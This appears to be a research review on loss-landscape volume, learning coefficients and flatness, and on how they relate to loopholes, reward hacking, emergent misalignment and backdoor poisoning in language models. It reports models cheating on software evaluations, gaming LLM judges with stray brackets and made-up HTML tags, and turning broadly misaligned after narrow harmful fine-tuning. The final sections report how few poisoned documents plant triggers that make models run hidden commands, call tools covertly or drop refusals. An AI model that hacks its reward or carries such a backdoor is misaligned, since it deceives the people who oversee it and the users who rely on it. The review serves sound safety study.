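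The larger group in the sentence task used a shortcut too. Its networks took account of grammar, but they tended to accept any second sentence that was a grammatical unit of the first, as "the dog barked" is in "If the dog barked, the cat ran". The groups also differed in accuracy on ordinary sentences, so the networks on either side of the barrier were not otherwise equally good.

More training did not reliably stop networks from relying on the shortcut. On the duplicate-question task, some of these networks near the boundary drifted towards the larger group, but those near the centre of their own group became more firmly separated from it. Straight-line connections early in training could therefore help predict which rule a network will end up using.

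The share of runs that end in each group estimates how often SGD finds it. Testing the volume hypothesis would require comparing these shares with the volumes of the two regions, which Juneja and colleagues did not measure. The shortcut region also contains more than one function, since networks interpolated between two shortcut networks had a lower loss on the special sentences than either original network, though not always a higher accuracy.

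### Image networks that rely on different cues

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, controlled the shortcut by adding a small box to CIFAR-10 images whose position indicated the label. Networks trained on these images relied on the box, while networks trained on the plain images ignored it. Both kinds of network do well on images with an informative box.

Straight lines between networks that used the loophole and networks that used the intended solution crossed a barrier, even after activation matching. But when Lubana and colleagues trained a third weight setting to bend the path between two such networks, they easily found curves along which accuracy stayed high. Any low-loss path is enough to connect a region, so the loophole and the intended solution can lie in the same low-loss region. Requiring straight lines divides weight space into smaller regions,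 so the volume of "the region of the loophole" depends on whether the paths must be straight or may curve.

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if two networks cannot be linearly connected, even after accounting for symmetries of the architecture, they must rely on different features of the input. The hand-built networks from *Git Re-Basin* are a counterexample if reordering neurons is the only symmetry allowed, because they compute the same function but cannot be linearly connected. In that case, the conjecture can hold only for networks that training finds.

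The reverse inference is also unsafe, because a network can rely on a loophole even when no barrier separates it from one that doesn't. Suppose a model outputs ax₁ + bx₂, where x₁ is the intended feature, x₂ is a loophole, and both always equal the target in training. The settings (a, b) = (1, 0) and (0, 1) fit the training data perfectly, and so does every point on the line between them. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge such cases.

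Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to practice. They first trained networks on data in which some images had the informative box, then fine-tuned them on 2,500 images without it. With small or medium learning rates, the networks usually stayed linearly connected to their starting point and kept using the box. They also tried a method that adds two penalties, one to create a barrier between the old and new weights and one to make the network's internal response the same with and without the box. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. CIFAR-100 is a similar dataset with 100 classes, and in its images the box's colour also carried information.

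| Data, share of images with box | Fine-tuning | No box | Informative box | Box at random | Informative box, wrong image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 60% | Ordinary | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | With penalties | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 90% | Ordinary | 25.2 | 79.2 | 9.8 | 57.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 90% | With penalties | 28.5 | 72.9 | 23.2 | 46.0 |

After ordinary fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the network appeared to work well on clean images, but a misplaced box reduced its accuracy to 23.6 per cent. When the box indicated one class and the image showed another, the network predicted the box's class 83.4 per cent of the time. On CIFAR-10 the penalties nearly eliminated this reliance on the box, but on CIFAR-100 they only reduced it. They also require images with the box during fine-tuning, which the ordinary method does not use, so the improvement cannot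 be attributed to the barrier alone. Lubana and colleagues found that both penalties were important, because the barrier pushes the network away from its old solution and the second penalty determines which feature it stops using.

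## When a loophole fits better than the intended solution

In Lubana and colleagues' images, a network could do well by relying on either the box or the picture, as long as the box was informative. But some training signals have flaws that make the loophole fit better than the intended solution. If human graders tend to give longer answers higher marks, a network that uses length will predict the marks better than one that uses only quality. The posterior then depends on both volume and fit.

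### Adding up volume and fit

With a likelihood of e^(−L), where L is the total training loss, Bayes' rule gives the log-odds of the loophole against the intended solution:

log-odds = ln(V_loophole / V_intended) + (L_intended − L_loophole)

V is the prior volume of each solution, and both terms are in nats.

If the two solutions fit equally well, the second term is zero and their relative probability depends only on volume. A loophole with twice the volume of the intended solution is twice as probable after ten examples or ten million, provided the extra examples don't distinguish the two.

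If the loophole has a smaller volume than the intended solution but fits better, its disadvantage in volume stays fixed while its advantage in fit grows with every example. Suppose the intended solution has e¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁴³) times the volume, but the loophole's loss is lower by 0.01 nats per example. The two are equally probable at 10,000 examples, and the loophole is about 22,000 times as probable at 11,000.

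If a loophole has a larger volume than the intended solution and also fits better, it is favored from the start, and more data with the same flaw increases its advantage. The designers would therefore have to change the training signal or the network.

A small flaw in the labels is enough to give the loophole an advantage of 0.01 nats per example. Suppose that the loophole predicts every label, while the intended rule gets one label in 760 wrong. A network that follows the intended rule minimises its average loss by giving its answers a probability of 759/760, which leaves a loss of about 0.01 nats per example. Memorising the exceptions would not help if volume falls as 2^(−K), because recording which examples are exceptions also takes about 0.01 nats per example. Under the all-or-nothing likelihood, a single flawed label rules out the intended solution.

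### The learning coefficient

So far, each solution has had a fixed volume. In a network with continuous weights, a solution's volume depends on the cutoff for how well the weights must fit the data, and more data makes the effective cutoff stricter. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes how the volume shrinks as a result.

Let v(c) be the prior volume of the weights whose average loss is within c of the minimum. For small c, v(c) is roughly proportional to c^λ, apart from a possible logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, describe it as the number of bits needed to specify weights that are twice as close to the minimum loss. With λ = 20, halving c divides the volume by 2²⁰, or about a million.

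Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives two simple examples. If the loss is w² for a single weight between −1 and 1, the weights with loss below c form an interval of length 2√c, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is a²b² for two weights in the same range, it is zero along both axes. The region with loss below c is then a cross whose area shrinks as √c times a logarithm, so λ is still 1/2. When c is 0.0001, the cross covers about 5.6 per cent of the square. With the loss a² + b², which is zero only at the centre, λ is 1 and the region covers about 0.008 per cent.

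In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, a 2024 podcast interview, Murfet gives a rule of thumb that when a loss looks like a sum of squares near a minimum, λ is half the number of squares. If the loss constrains eight of ten weights, λ is 4. Ordinary statistical theory assumes that every weight matters, which would make λ half the number of weights. In neural networks, λ can be much smaller because many changes to the weights leave the function unchanged.

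Researchers estimate λ near a trained network by running Langevin sampling close to its weights and measuring how much the average loss rises. A large rise means the loss constrains many directions.

The learning coefficient enters the posterior because n examples multiply the weight of a setting by e^(−nc) if its average loss is c above the minimum. Settings with c far above 1/n therefore contribute almost nothing, and the remaining volume is roughly proportional to (1/n)^λ. If the minimum average loss in a region is L, the total posterior weight of the region is roughly e^(−nL) n^(−λ). Taking the negative logarithm gives the cost of a solution:

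cost ≈ nL + λ ln n

The solution with the lower free energy is more probable. In an invented example, the intended solution has λ = 20, while the loophole has λ = 50 and an average loss 0.01 nats lower.

| Training examples | Loophole's advantage in fit, nats | Intended solution's advantage from lower λ, nats | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 207 | Intended solution ahead by 197 |
| 3,000 | 30 | 240 | Intended solution ahead by 210 |
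| 10,000 | 100 | 276 | Intended solution ahead by 176 |
| 31,000 | 310 | 310 | About even |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 345 | Loophole ahead by 655 |

The loophole overtakes the intended solution when n/ln n = 30/0.01 = 3,000, which is at about 31,000 examples. Up to 3,000 examples, more data strengthens the intended solution, so experiments with small training sets could be falsely reassuring. Halving the loophole's advantage to 0.005 nats per example delays the crossing to about 67,000 examples but does not prevent it.

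The formula leaves out terms that don't grow as fast as ln n, including the prior density around each solution. If these terms favoured the intended solution by 100 nats, the crossing would move from 31,000 to about 42,000 examples. The formula is therefore more reliable for predicting which solution wins in the long run than for predicting the exact number of examples at which the crossing occurs.

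### Agents that prefer the corner

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extended this theory to reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts and receives rewards instead of correct answers. It replaced the loss with regret, the highest expected reward any policy (a rule for choosing actions) could earn minus the expected reward of the agent's policy.

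The posterior weights each setting of the network's parameters by its prior density times e^(−nβG), where n is the number of episodes, G is the estimated regret and β is a positive constant. Earlier versions of the agent may have produced some of the episodes, so the regret estimate gives more weight to episodes that the policy being evaluated would have been more likely to produce.

Elliott and colleagues proved that the posterior weight of a small region around a minimum is roughly proportional to e^(−nβG) n^(−λ), again apart from a logarithmic factor. The theorem assumes that no possible episode earns more than the best expected reward from its starting point. This is true, for example, if actions have predictable results and the network can express an optimal policy. For a minimum that is not the best, the theorem also requires a condition on the variance of the regret estimates, which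 researchers must check separately.

The theorem implies that a simple policy with higher regret can be more probable than a complex policy with lower regret until there are enough episodes. The number of episodes needed depends on β. Unlike log-probabilities, rewards have no natural unit, so the theory does not determine this number unless someone chooses a scale.

The test of this idea used a grid of 11 by 11 cells, where a mouse earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese and earns more if it gets there sooner. In the main setting, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40 per cent of episodes and in a random cell in the rest. Training typically went through three stages. The mouse first moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. It then headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if the cheese was on the way. Finally, it went straight to the cheese.

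Across 25 training runs, the estimated λ averaged 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. Regret fell sharply at each transition while λ rose, as Elliott and colleagues had predicted. In some settings that discounted later rewards less, agents went directly from the first stage to the third.

If training had stopped in the second stage, the agent would have pursued the corner instead of the cheese, its intended goal. Elliott and colleagues argue that a simple but misaligned policy could similarly remain more probable than the intended one when training is limited. This loophole is simpler than the intended policy but fits worse, so more training removes it. More training has the opposite effect in the example with λ = 50, where the loophole is more complex but fits better. If the cheese is always in the corner during training, both policies fit equally well. Earlier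 work that Elliott and colleagues cite found that agents trained this way go to the corner even when the cheese is elsewhere.

The stages are weak evidence that training samples from the posterior, because gradient descent can produce similar stages without sampling. Levine describes a network with only linear layers, in which noiseless gradient descent learns strong patterns in the data before weak ones. The learned strength a of each pattern follows τ da/dt = 2a(s − a), where s is its true strength and τ sets the timescale. Starting from a = 0.001, a pattern with s = 1 reaches half its final strength after about 3.5τ, and one with s = 0.5 after about 6.2τ. The loss falls in steps if the patterns differ enough in strength. The gridworld result therefore supports λ as a measure of a policy's complexity more than the Bayesian account of why the policy changes.

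Elliott and colleagues also suggest that reward models (networks trained to predict human preferences) may learn "longer is better" because it is simpler than judging quality. They add that acquiring resources might be simpler to represent than many policies tailored to different environments. The gridworld experiments do not test either suggestion.

### Two rules for brackets

Wang and Murfet tested whether differences in λ influence which of two equally good solutions training finds. They trained small transformers to decide whether a string of up to 40 brackets is correctly nested. The training set leaves out strings that have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are wrongly nested, such as "())(". A network can therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by counting the two kinds of bracket. The omitted strings show which rule it has learned,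 because only a network that counts accepts them.

The researchers estimated how giving more weight to each training string would change λ for networks that had learned each rule. They then built new training sets from the kinds of string for which the change in λ differed most between the two rules. One set contained many strings that were correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. Both rules reject these strings, but adding them raised λ for networks that checked nesting and barely changed it for networks that counted. If training favours a lower λ, more networks trained on this set should learn to count.

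Wang and Murfet trained 100 networks on each version of the data. Average accuracy on the omitted strings was 31.0 per cent with the original data and 0.4 per cent with the new set, where all 100 networks learned to count.

Another set contained many strings whose numbers of opening and closing brackets differed by two. Wang and Murfet expected these strings to raise λ for counting, but λ fell for both rules. It fell more for nesting, so the difference in λ still moved in favour of nesting, and average accuracy rose to 49.7 per cent.

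In both tests, the outcome therefore followed the relative change in λ. However, the changes to the data replaced more than a third of the incorrect strings in one set and about two thirds in the other, which could have affected training in ways unrelated to λ.

The result with the original data is also hard to reconcile with exact sampling from the posterior. When two solutions fit equally well, the formula gives odds of n raised to the difference in λ, where n is the number of training examples. With 200,000 examples, a difference of 1 would give odds of 200,000 to 1 for one rule over the other. Yet training produced a mixture of both rules. Exact sampling would produce that mixture only if the values of λ were almost equal or other terms happened to cancel the difference.

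If the designers wanted the network to check nesting, counting would be a loophole. The experiment suggests that they could make counting less common by choosing different training strings, even if both rules label those strings correctly. But before Wang and Murfet could choose the data, they needed networks that had learned each rule, and they needed the strings omitted from training to tell those networks apart.

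### Reward as evidence about outputs

A different kind of posterior appears when developers fine-tune a language model to earn a high reward while penalising it for moving too far from the model they started with. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, analyse the usual objective:

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here π₀(x) is the probability that the starting model produces the text x, π(x) is the same probability for the fine-tuned model, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty.

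The best possible distribution is

π*(x) = π₀(x) e^(r(x)/β) / Z

where r(x) is the reward for x and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into β ln Z − β × KL(π, π*), which is largest when π equals π*. The starting model acts as the prior, and the reward acts as evidence. Without the penalty, the best distribution would put all its probability on the outputs with the highest reward.

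If β is 0.05 and one output earns 1 more unit of reward than another, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million. Suppose the starting model gives a loophole answer once in a million tries and an intended answer otherwise, and the loophole earns 1 more unit of reward. Then π* produces the loophole about 485 times as often as the intended answer. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and the loophole makes up about 2 per cent of answers.

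This prior is over the outputs of one trained model, whereas prior volume depends on what random weights compute. An answer that the starting model rarely gives could come from a policy with a large volume in weight space, and vice versa, so the factor of e²⁰ does not indicate λ or volume. The number of training examples also does not appear in π*, so further training brings the model closer to the same target instead of adding evidence.

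Korbak and colleagues distinguish between choosing the wrong target distribution and failing to approximate the right one. If a loophole earns too much reward, the target is wrong, and approximating it more closely makes the loophole more common. They acknowledge that their account does not yet explain some experimental results, such as the finding that average reward during this kind of training rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence from the starting model.

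### If training does not reach the posterior

All these calculations describe where probability would end up if training sampled from the posterior. Wang and Murfet call the match between SGD and the posterior a hypothesis, and Elliott and colleagues leave the exact relationship as an open problem. In the AXRP interview, Murfet said it was unclear whether the theory's sudden changes between solutions matter for very large models.

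In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) studied modular addition in small networks whose units square their inputs. In their analysis, the memorising solution has a higher λ than the generalising one, so when their losses are nearly equal, the posterior should eventually favour the generalising solution. But training stays near the memorising solution long after the network has fitted the training data. They therefore use λ to compare the solutions, but attribute the timing of the switch to the optimiser.

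This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that the low-loss region shrinks as a network groks. Part of the explanation may be that λ measures how fast a region's volume shrinks as the loss cutoff c is lowered, not how large the volume is at a particular cutoff. Suppose the memorising region has volume c⁵⁰ and the generalising region has volume 10⁻⁴⁰c²⁰. At a cutoff of 0.1, the memorising region is larger by a factor of 10¹⁰. At 0.01, the generalising region is larger by a factor of 10²⁰. The region with the smaller learning coefficient can therefore have the smaller volume at a particular cutoff.

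If SGD rarely moves between low-loss regions, it may not reach the posterior. This can help, since the crossing at 31,000 examples may then never happen in practice, but training may also end in an easily reached loophole that the posterior strongly disfavours.

The same applies to fine-tuning on a reward, because the model learns only from outputs it produces. If the starting model gives a loophole answer once in a billion tries, a run that samples a million answers will probably never produce it, even if the target distribution gives it high probability. But if a more common answer earns part of the extra reward, learning to give that answer could also make the full loophole more likely.

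## Flatness and reward hacking in language-model training

A language model hacks its reward when it earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks than by any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR estimates that the model completes half of tasks that take a skilled person about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure. If cheating counts as success, the estimate rises to more than 270 hours. METR considers neither estimate robust.

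Developers usually try to prevent reward hacking with the KL penalty described earlier, which keeps the fine-tuned model close to the one it started from, but this does not always work. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a Llama model with 8 billion weights learned to hack the model that judged its answers in much the same way at all four penalty strengths. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training had made hacks rarer, but a strong KL penalty cancelled that benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 per cent because it held the model to its original mix of hacks and correct answers.

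Flatness might offer a better defence against reward hacking. If hacks lie in narrow, sharp regions of weight space and intended solutions lie in wide, flat ones, training that samples solutions by volume should mostly avoid hacks, and a method that favours flat regions should avoid them more reliably.

### From a flat maximum to an accurate reward

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) derived a link between flatness and the accuracy of the reward in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They call the reward used in training a proxy because it only approximates the true reward, which reflects what the designers want.

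The argument assumes a model whose output is a point in a continuous space plus Gaussian noise. A small change to the weights moves the average output slightly. At a flat maximum, no such change lowers the expected proxy reward by much, so small shifts in the average output don't either. If the proxy's slope also changes smoothly, it must be small near the average output, so the model will rarely produce two similar outputs with very different proxy rewards.

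Such a pair reveals an error in the proxy, provided that similar outputs always have similar true rewards. Suppose the true rewards of two similar outputs never differ by more than d, and let P be the probability that two outputs from the model are similar but have proxy rewards more than K apart. If K is larger than d, then

excess loss ≥ 2(σ(K) − σ(d))² P

where σ is the logistic function. The loss measures how well the proxy predicts which of two answers people prefer, and the excess is how much worse it does than the true reward. With K = 2, d = 0.5 and P = 0.1, the excess is at least 0.013 nats per comparison.

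This is only a lower bound on the error. A flat maximum makes the bound smaller, which allows the proxy to be accurate but doesn't guarantee it. A reward model that gives every answer the same score is smooth but useless. One that adds a little reward for each extra word is also smooth, and a model can hack it by writing longer answers. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that a maximum can be flat but wrong, in which case their method could even cause hacking, although they did not observe this.

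The assumptions also fit language models poorly. Text is discrete, and changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong. Flatness in weight space depends on the scale of the weights, as in the rescaled ReLU networks.

### Penalising steep gradients

The method maximises the expected proxy reward minus γ times the squared size of its gradient, where γ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient is zero at the top of any smooth peak, however sharp, so the penalty applies only below the top. If the reward falls away from its peak as ½λx², the squared gradient at a height h below the top is 2λh. A peak with 100 times the curvature therefore has 100 times the penalty at the same height below the top.

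An exact calculation would need second derivatives, so Ackermann and colleagues estimate the effect from two gradients:

1. Generate a batch of responses and compute g₁, the gradient of the training loss, which is the negative of the expected reward.
2. Move the weights by εg₁, with ε = 0.001, and compute the gradient g₂ there on the same responses.
3. Restore the original weights.
4. Update them using g₁ + γ(g₂ − g₁)/ε instead of g₁.

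In one mathematics experiment, this lengthened each update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

In a direction where the loss has curvature c, the combined gradient is about g₁(1 + γc). Where the reward climbs more and more steeply, c is negative, so the penalty shrinks the step. With γ = 0.001, a curvature of −500 halves the step, before any clipping or rescaling by Adam.

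Ackermann and colleagues also tried a less direct method called reference resets, which keeps the KL penalty but makes the current model the new reference, usually every 200 steps. In theory, k rounds at penalty strength β should lead to the same best distribution as a single run at strength β/k, but in the experiments resets did better than any fixed strength they tried.

They tested resets on summaries of Reddit posts, using a separate reward model to represent the true preferences. The share of summaries that beat a reference summary rose from 62.2 to 78.1 per cent for a Pythia model with a billion weights. Two of the three other models also improved, by 8 and 16 points. After each reset, the gradient grew and then shrank, and as it shrank, the sharpness and the proxy's error also fell. This fits the theory, but all three might also have fallen because the model was settling near its new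 reference.

### Three kinds of reward

The main experiments used Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion weights and three kinds of reward:

- A learned reward model scored replies to general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences used to train it and later judged how often the replies beat reference answers.
- Fixed rules rewarded correct answers and proper formatting on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.
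- A small language model that could see the right answer graded responses to the same mathematics problems from 1 to 5. The formatting rewards remained.

The table gives win rates for the learned reward model and accuracy for the other two, in per cent.

| Reward | Model size, billions of weights | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned model | 0.5 | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
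| Learned model | 1.5 | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Learned model | 3 | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Fixed rules | 0.5 | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Fixed rules | 1.5 | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Language model as judge | 0.5 | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Language model as judge | 1.5 | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

The clearest hacking occurred with the language-model judge. Without a penalty, the smaller model learned to add unnecessary brackets and made-up HTML tags, which raised the judge's score while accuracy fell. The gradient grew as the hacking began.

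The term "reward hacking" fits less well when fixed rules determine the reward. The model trained without the gradient penalty put too much weight on formatting, which is easier to get right than the answer. On MATH, a set of harder problems, its accuracy in the most difficult categories fell from 15.2 to 14.3 per cent between steps 250 and 1,000, while the accuracy of the model trained with the penalty rose from 15.4 to 16.2 per cent. These small differences show uneven learning more than the exploitation of a flaw.

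Ackermann and colleagues did not tune the strength of either penalty for the mathematics tasks, so part of the gradient penalty's large lead over the KL penalty there may come from a poorly chosen KL strength.

### Are hacks sharp, or only slower to reach?

The penalty could work because hacks lie in sharp regions and it keeps the model out of those regions, or it could simply delay reward hacking.

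The gradient penalty does not simply slow all learning. With the learned reward model, training with the gradient penalty used a higher learning rate than training with the KL penalty, and it reached its stopping point sooner in all three repetitions at 1.5 billion weights. In another test, a strong gradient penalty reduced the proxy's error below its level at the start of training. Staying near the starting model would not be expected to lower the error, although it may also have fallen because the pairs of answers became easier to compare.

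*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026), a study of image generation, supports the link between abrupt changes in reward and errors. When the reward changed faster as the image changed, scores on two measures of human preference tended to be lower, with correlations of −0.80 and −0.67. Because the study measured sharpness with respect to the image, it provides no evidence about flatness in weight space.

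The best evidence that the gradient penalty only delays reward hacking comes from Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on mathematics problems with a loophole planted in the prompts, then measured its true reward without the loophole. After one pass through the data, the true reward was 0.19 with ordinary training, 0.39 with the gradient penalty and 0.44 with SAM. After two passes, it was zero for all three. Deng and colleagues were testing a rival method, and they describe the study as preliminary.

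Their own method kept the true reward above 0.5. It allows the weights to move only in the main directions they took during a short period of training on clean data. It therefore uses information about the intended solution that a flatness penalty does not use.

The penalty may stop working once a hack is established because of how these methods compute gradients. The model generates several responses to each prompt, and training reinforces those that receive more than the group's average reward. If every response uses the hack and receives the full reward, none is above average, so the gradient is zero and the hack incurs no penalty. In *SAGE* (2026), models trained without a KL penalty received higher training rewards but did worse in the final evaluation, and their gradients were smaller throughout. A small gradient therefore does not show that the model is behaving as intended, although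 a growing one may be a sign that a hack is starting.

Some hacks may also be sharper than others. Stray brackets raise a judge's score through a quirk of the judge, so a small change in formatting can change the score a lot. When a loophole is present in every prompt, a simple rule can exploit it every time. This resembles the earlier contrast between memorised exceptions and short loophole rules, though neither group measured the volume of its hacks.

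Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove a more general limit in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. Suppose an automatic checker accepts both answer A and answer B, but only one is correct. The rewards are the same whichever it is, so a method that uses only the model and the checker's verdicts will treat the answers the same way in both cases. If it suppresses B when B is a hack, it will also suppress B when B is correct. Flatness can help if hacks are sharper than correct answers, but it can't guarantee protection. Moya and colleagues propose auditing some of the accepted answers for correctness.

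*Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) uses SAM, which favors flat minima, to stop training from discarding unusual correct answers. But the method counts any answer the checker accepts as correct, so in principle it could also preserve unusual reward hacks.

### Why narrow training has broad effects

Flatness may also favour unwanted behaviour in emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on harmful examples from one narrow area makes a model behave badly in many others. For instance, a model trained on bad medical advice may express a desire for world domination. Turner, Soligo and colleagues report in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that a survey of experts, conducted before the first results appeared, showed that this was highly unexpected.

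A model trained on bad medical advice can learn at least two solutions, a narrow one that gives bad advice only on medical questions and a broad one that behaves badly in general. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples led to the broad solution. The model gave misaligned answers to about 40 per cent of general questions and bad advice on about 60 per cent of medical ones. Adding good advice from other areas did not produce a useful narrow solution. Broad misalignment still appeared when bad medical advice was only a sixth of the data, and when enough good advice was added to remove it, the model rarely gave bad medical advice either.

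They obtained the narrow solution by adding a KL penalty for changes in behaviour on non-medical questions. The resulting models gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time and no misaligned answers to the general test questions. The researchers then compared three pairs of broad and narrow solutions. One pair added a fixed vector to the model's activations at a single layer, another used small LoRA adapters, and the third used larger ones.

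To compare efficiency, Soligo and colleagues scaled each trained change up and down and measured the loss on the medical examples. The broad solution reached a lower loss, typically with a smaller change to the model.

To compare stability, they replaced each set of trained weights x with √(1 − ε²)x + εy, where y is random noise perpendicular to x. The narrow solution's loss rose more at every noise level. If y has the same length as x, the replacement changes the direction of the weight vector but not its length, so differences in scale can't explain the result.

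A broadly misaligned model fits medical data better than one specialised in bad medical advice. One of the researchers suggested that the narrow model must first identify medical questions, and that its rare mistakes add heavily to its loss. For example, if it gives the training answer a probability of 0.9 in 95 per cent of cases, but only 0.001 in the rest because it fails to identify the topic, its average loss is about 0.45 nats. A broad model that always gives the answer a probability of 0.8 has a loss of only 0.22 nats, although its average probability is lower. A commenter objected that language models should have no trouble identifying medical questions, and the explanation remains untested.

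The comparison suggests that the broad solution occupies the larger low-loss region near the original model, but it doesn't measure that region's volume. The broad solution also fits better, so volume may not be the only reason training reaches it. The narrow solution was trained with an extra penalty, so it may not be a minimum of the medical loss alone and might instead lie on a slope leading to the broad solution. Both regions lie near a pretrained model, so their sizes are weak evidence about the share of random initial weights that would produce either behaviour.

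Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for less harmful solutions by changing the learning-rate schedule. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, using schedules that lowered the learning rate smoothly, restarted it or cycled it up and down. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had both lower training loss and better general behaviour than the other. The largest improvement in behaviour within these pairs was small and shrank with more test data, which suggests that it was mostly noise.

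This agrees with Soligo and colleagues' finding that their narrow solution behaved better in general but had a higher loss. Zhang and colleagues' result is limited evidence about the landscape, though, because, as they acknowledge, all their runs may have reached the same minimum, or different minima that all produce broad misalignment.

Some evidence counts against a simple preference for the broad solution. Soligo and colleagues also obtained narrow misalignment without a KL penalty by training repeatedly on very few examples, about 4 for the small adapter and 15 to 25 for the larger one. However, these models gave bad medical advice much less often, and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) calls the cause of broad generalisation contested. It also cites evidence that misalignment scores for the same answers change substantially with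 the judge and the threshold, and do not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

Still, when Soligo and colleagues removed the KL penalty from their narrow models and continued training on bad medical advice, both the vector and the adapters returned to the broad solution. In these experiments, a model training on the harmful data kept the narrow behaviour only while the penalty remained in place.

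## Backdoors learned from a few hundred documents

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular feature, the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a harmless example. A language model answers simple factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but it agrees with the user if a certain short phrase comes before the question. Ordinary testing would not reveal this unless the tester guessed the phrase.

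Backdoors are a useful test of the volume hypothesis because a random or cleanly trained network would almost never have one. Nothing in clean data links the trigger to the behaviour. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* for a backdoor that makes an AI agent run an unwanted command. Their models trained without poisoned text did not produce the command on any test prompt, with or without the trigger. The prior volume of such a backdoor must be tiny, so backdoors would be very hard to plant if small volume were enough to keep training away from a solution.

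### A nearly constant number

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much poisoned text a backdoor needs. They trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, using about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per weight. The training text therefore ranged from about 12 billion tokens for the smallest model to 260 billion for the largest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through this text. The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

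They measured success by perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A model that gives each token in a text a probability of 1/50 has a perplexity of 50 on that text. They compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger on 300 test prompts, and took an increase of more than 50 as a sign of success.

With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. Those documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's. With 100 documents, no model reliably learned the backdoor.

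Model size and clean data grew together in this comparison, so their effects could have cancelled. To check this, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, plotted the attack's success against the number of poisoned documents each model had read. In the 600-million-weight model, the gibberish set in after roughly 150 to 250 documents, regardless of the amount of clean text. In the two largest models, the effect began to climb after only about 100 to 125. The number of documents needed therefore varied somewhat with model size, but it did not rise with the amount of clean data.

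Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger followed them, and varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They also gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a backdoor that switched its answers from English to German. This backdoor needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80 per cent success with datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. According to the formula they fitted to these runs, a dataset 100 times larger requires only about five more poisoned examples, although they warn that other formulas could fit about as well.

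### Later tests

*SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, testing a backdoor that makes the model call a software tool without the user's knowledge. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached 90 per cent success, even when those examples made up nearly half of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 examples. The share of poisoned data showed no steady relationship with the outcome. This supports the view that the number of poisoned examples is important, though the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. The threshold was at least eight times the one for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the figure of 250 is not universal.

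More complex behaviour can require far more poisoned data. Hu and colleagues trained models of three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent was poisoned, then gave them clean post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into a working agent. They counted a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the unwanted command. With one kind of trigger, the success rate was 13.1 per cent at 0.6 billion weights, 51.9 per cent at 1.7 billion and 92.7 per cent at 4 billion. With another kind, the largest model reached only 10.5 per cent.

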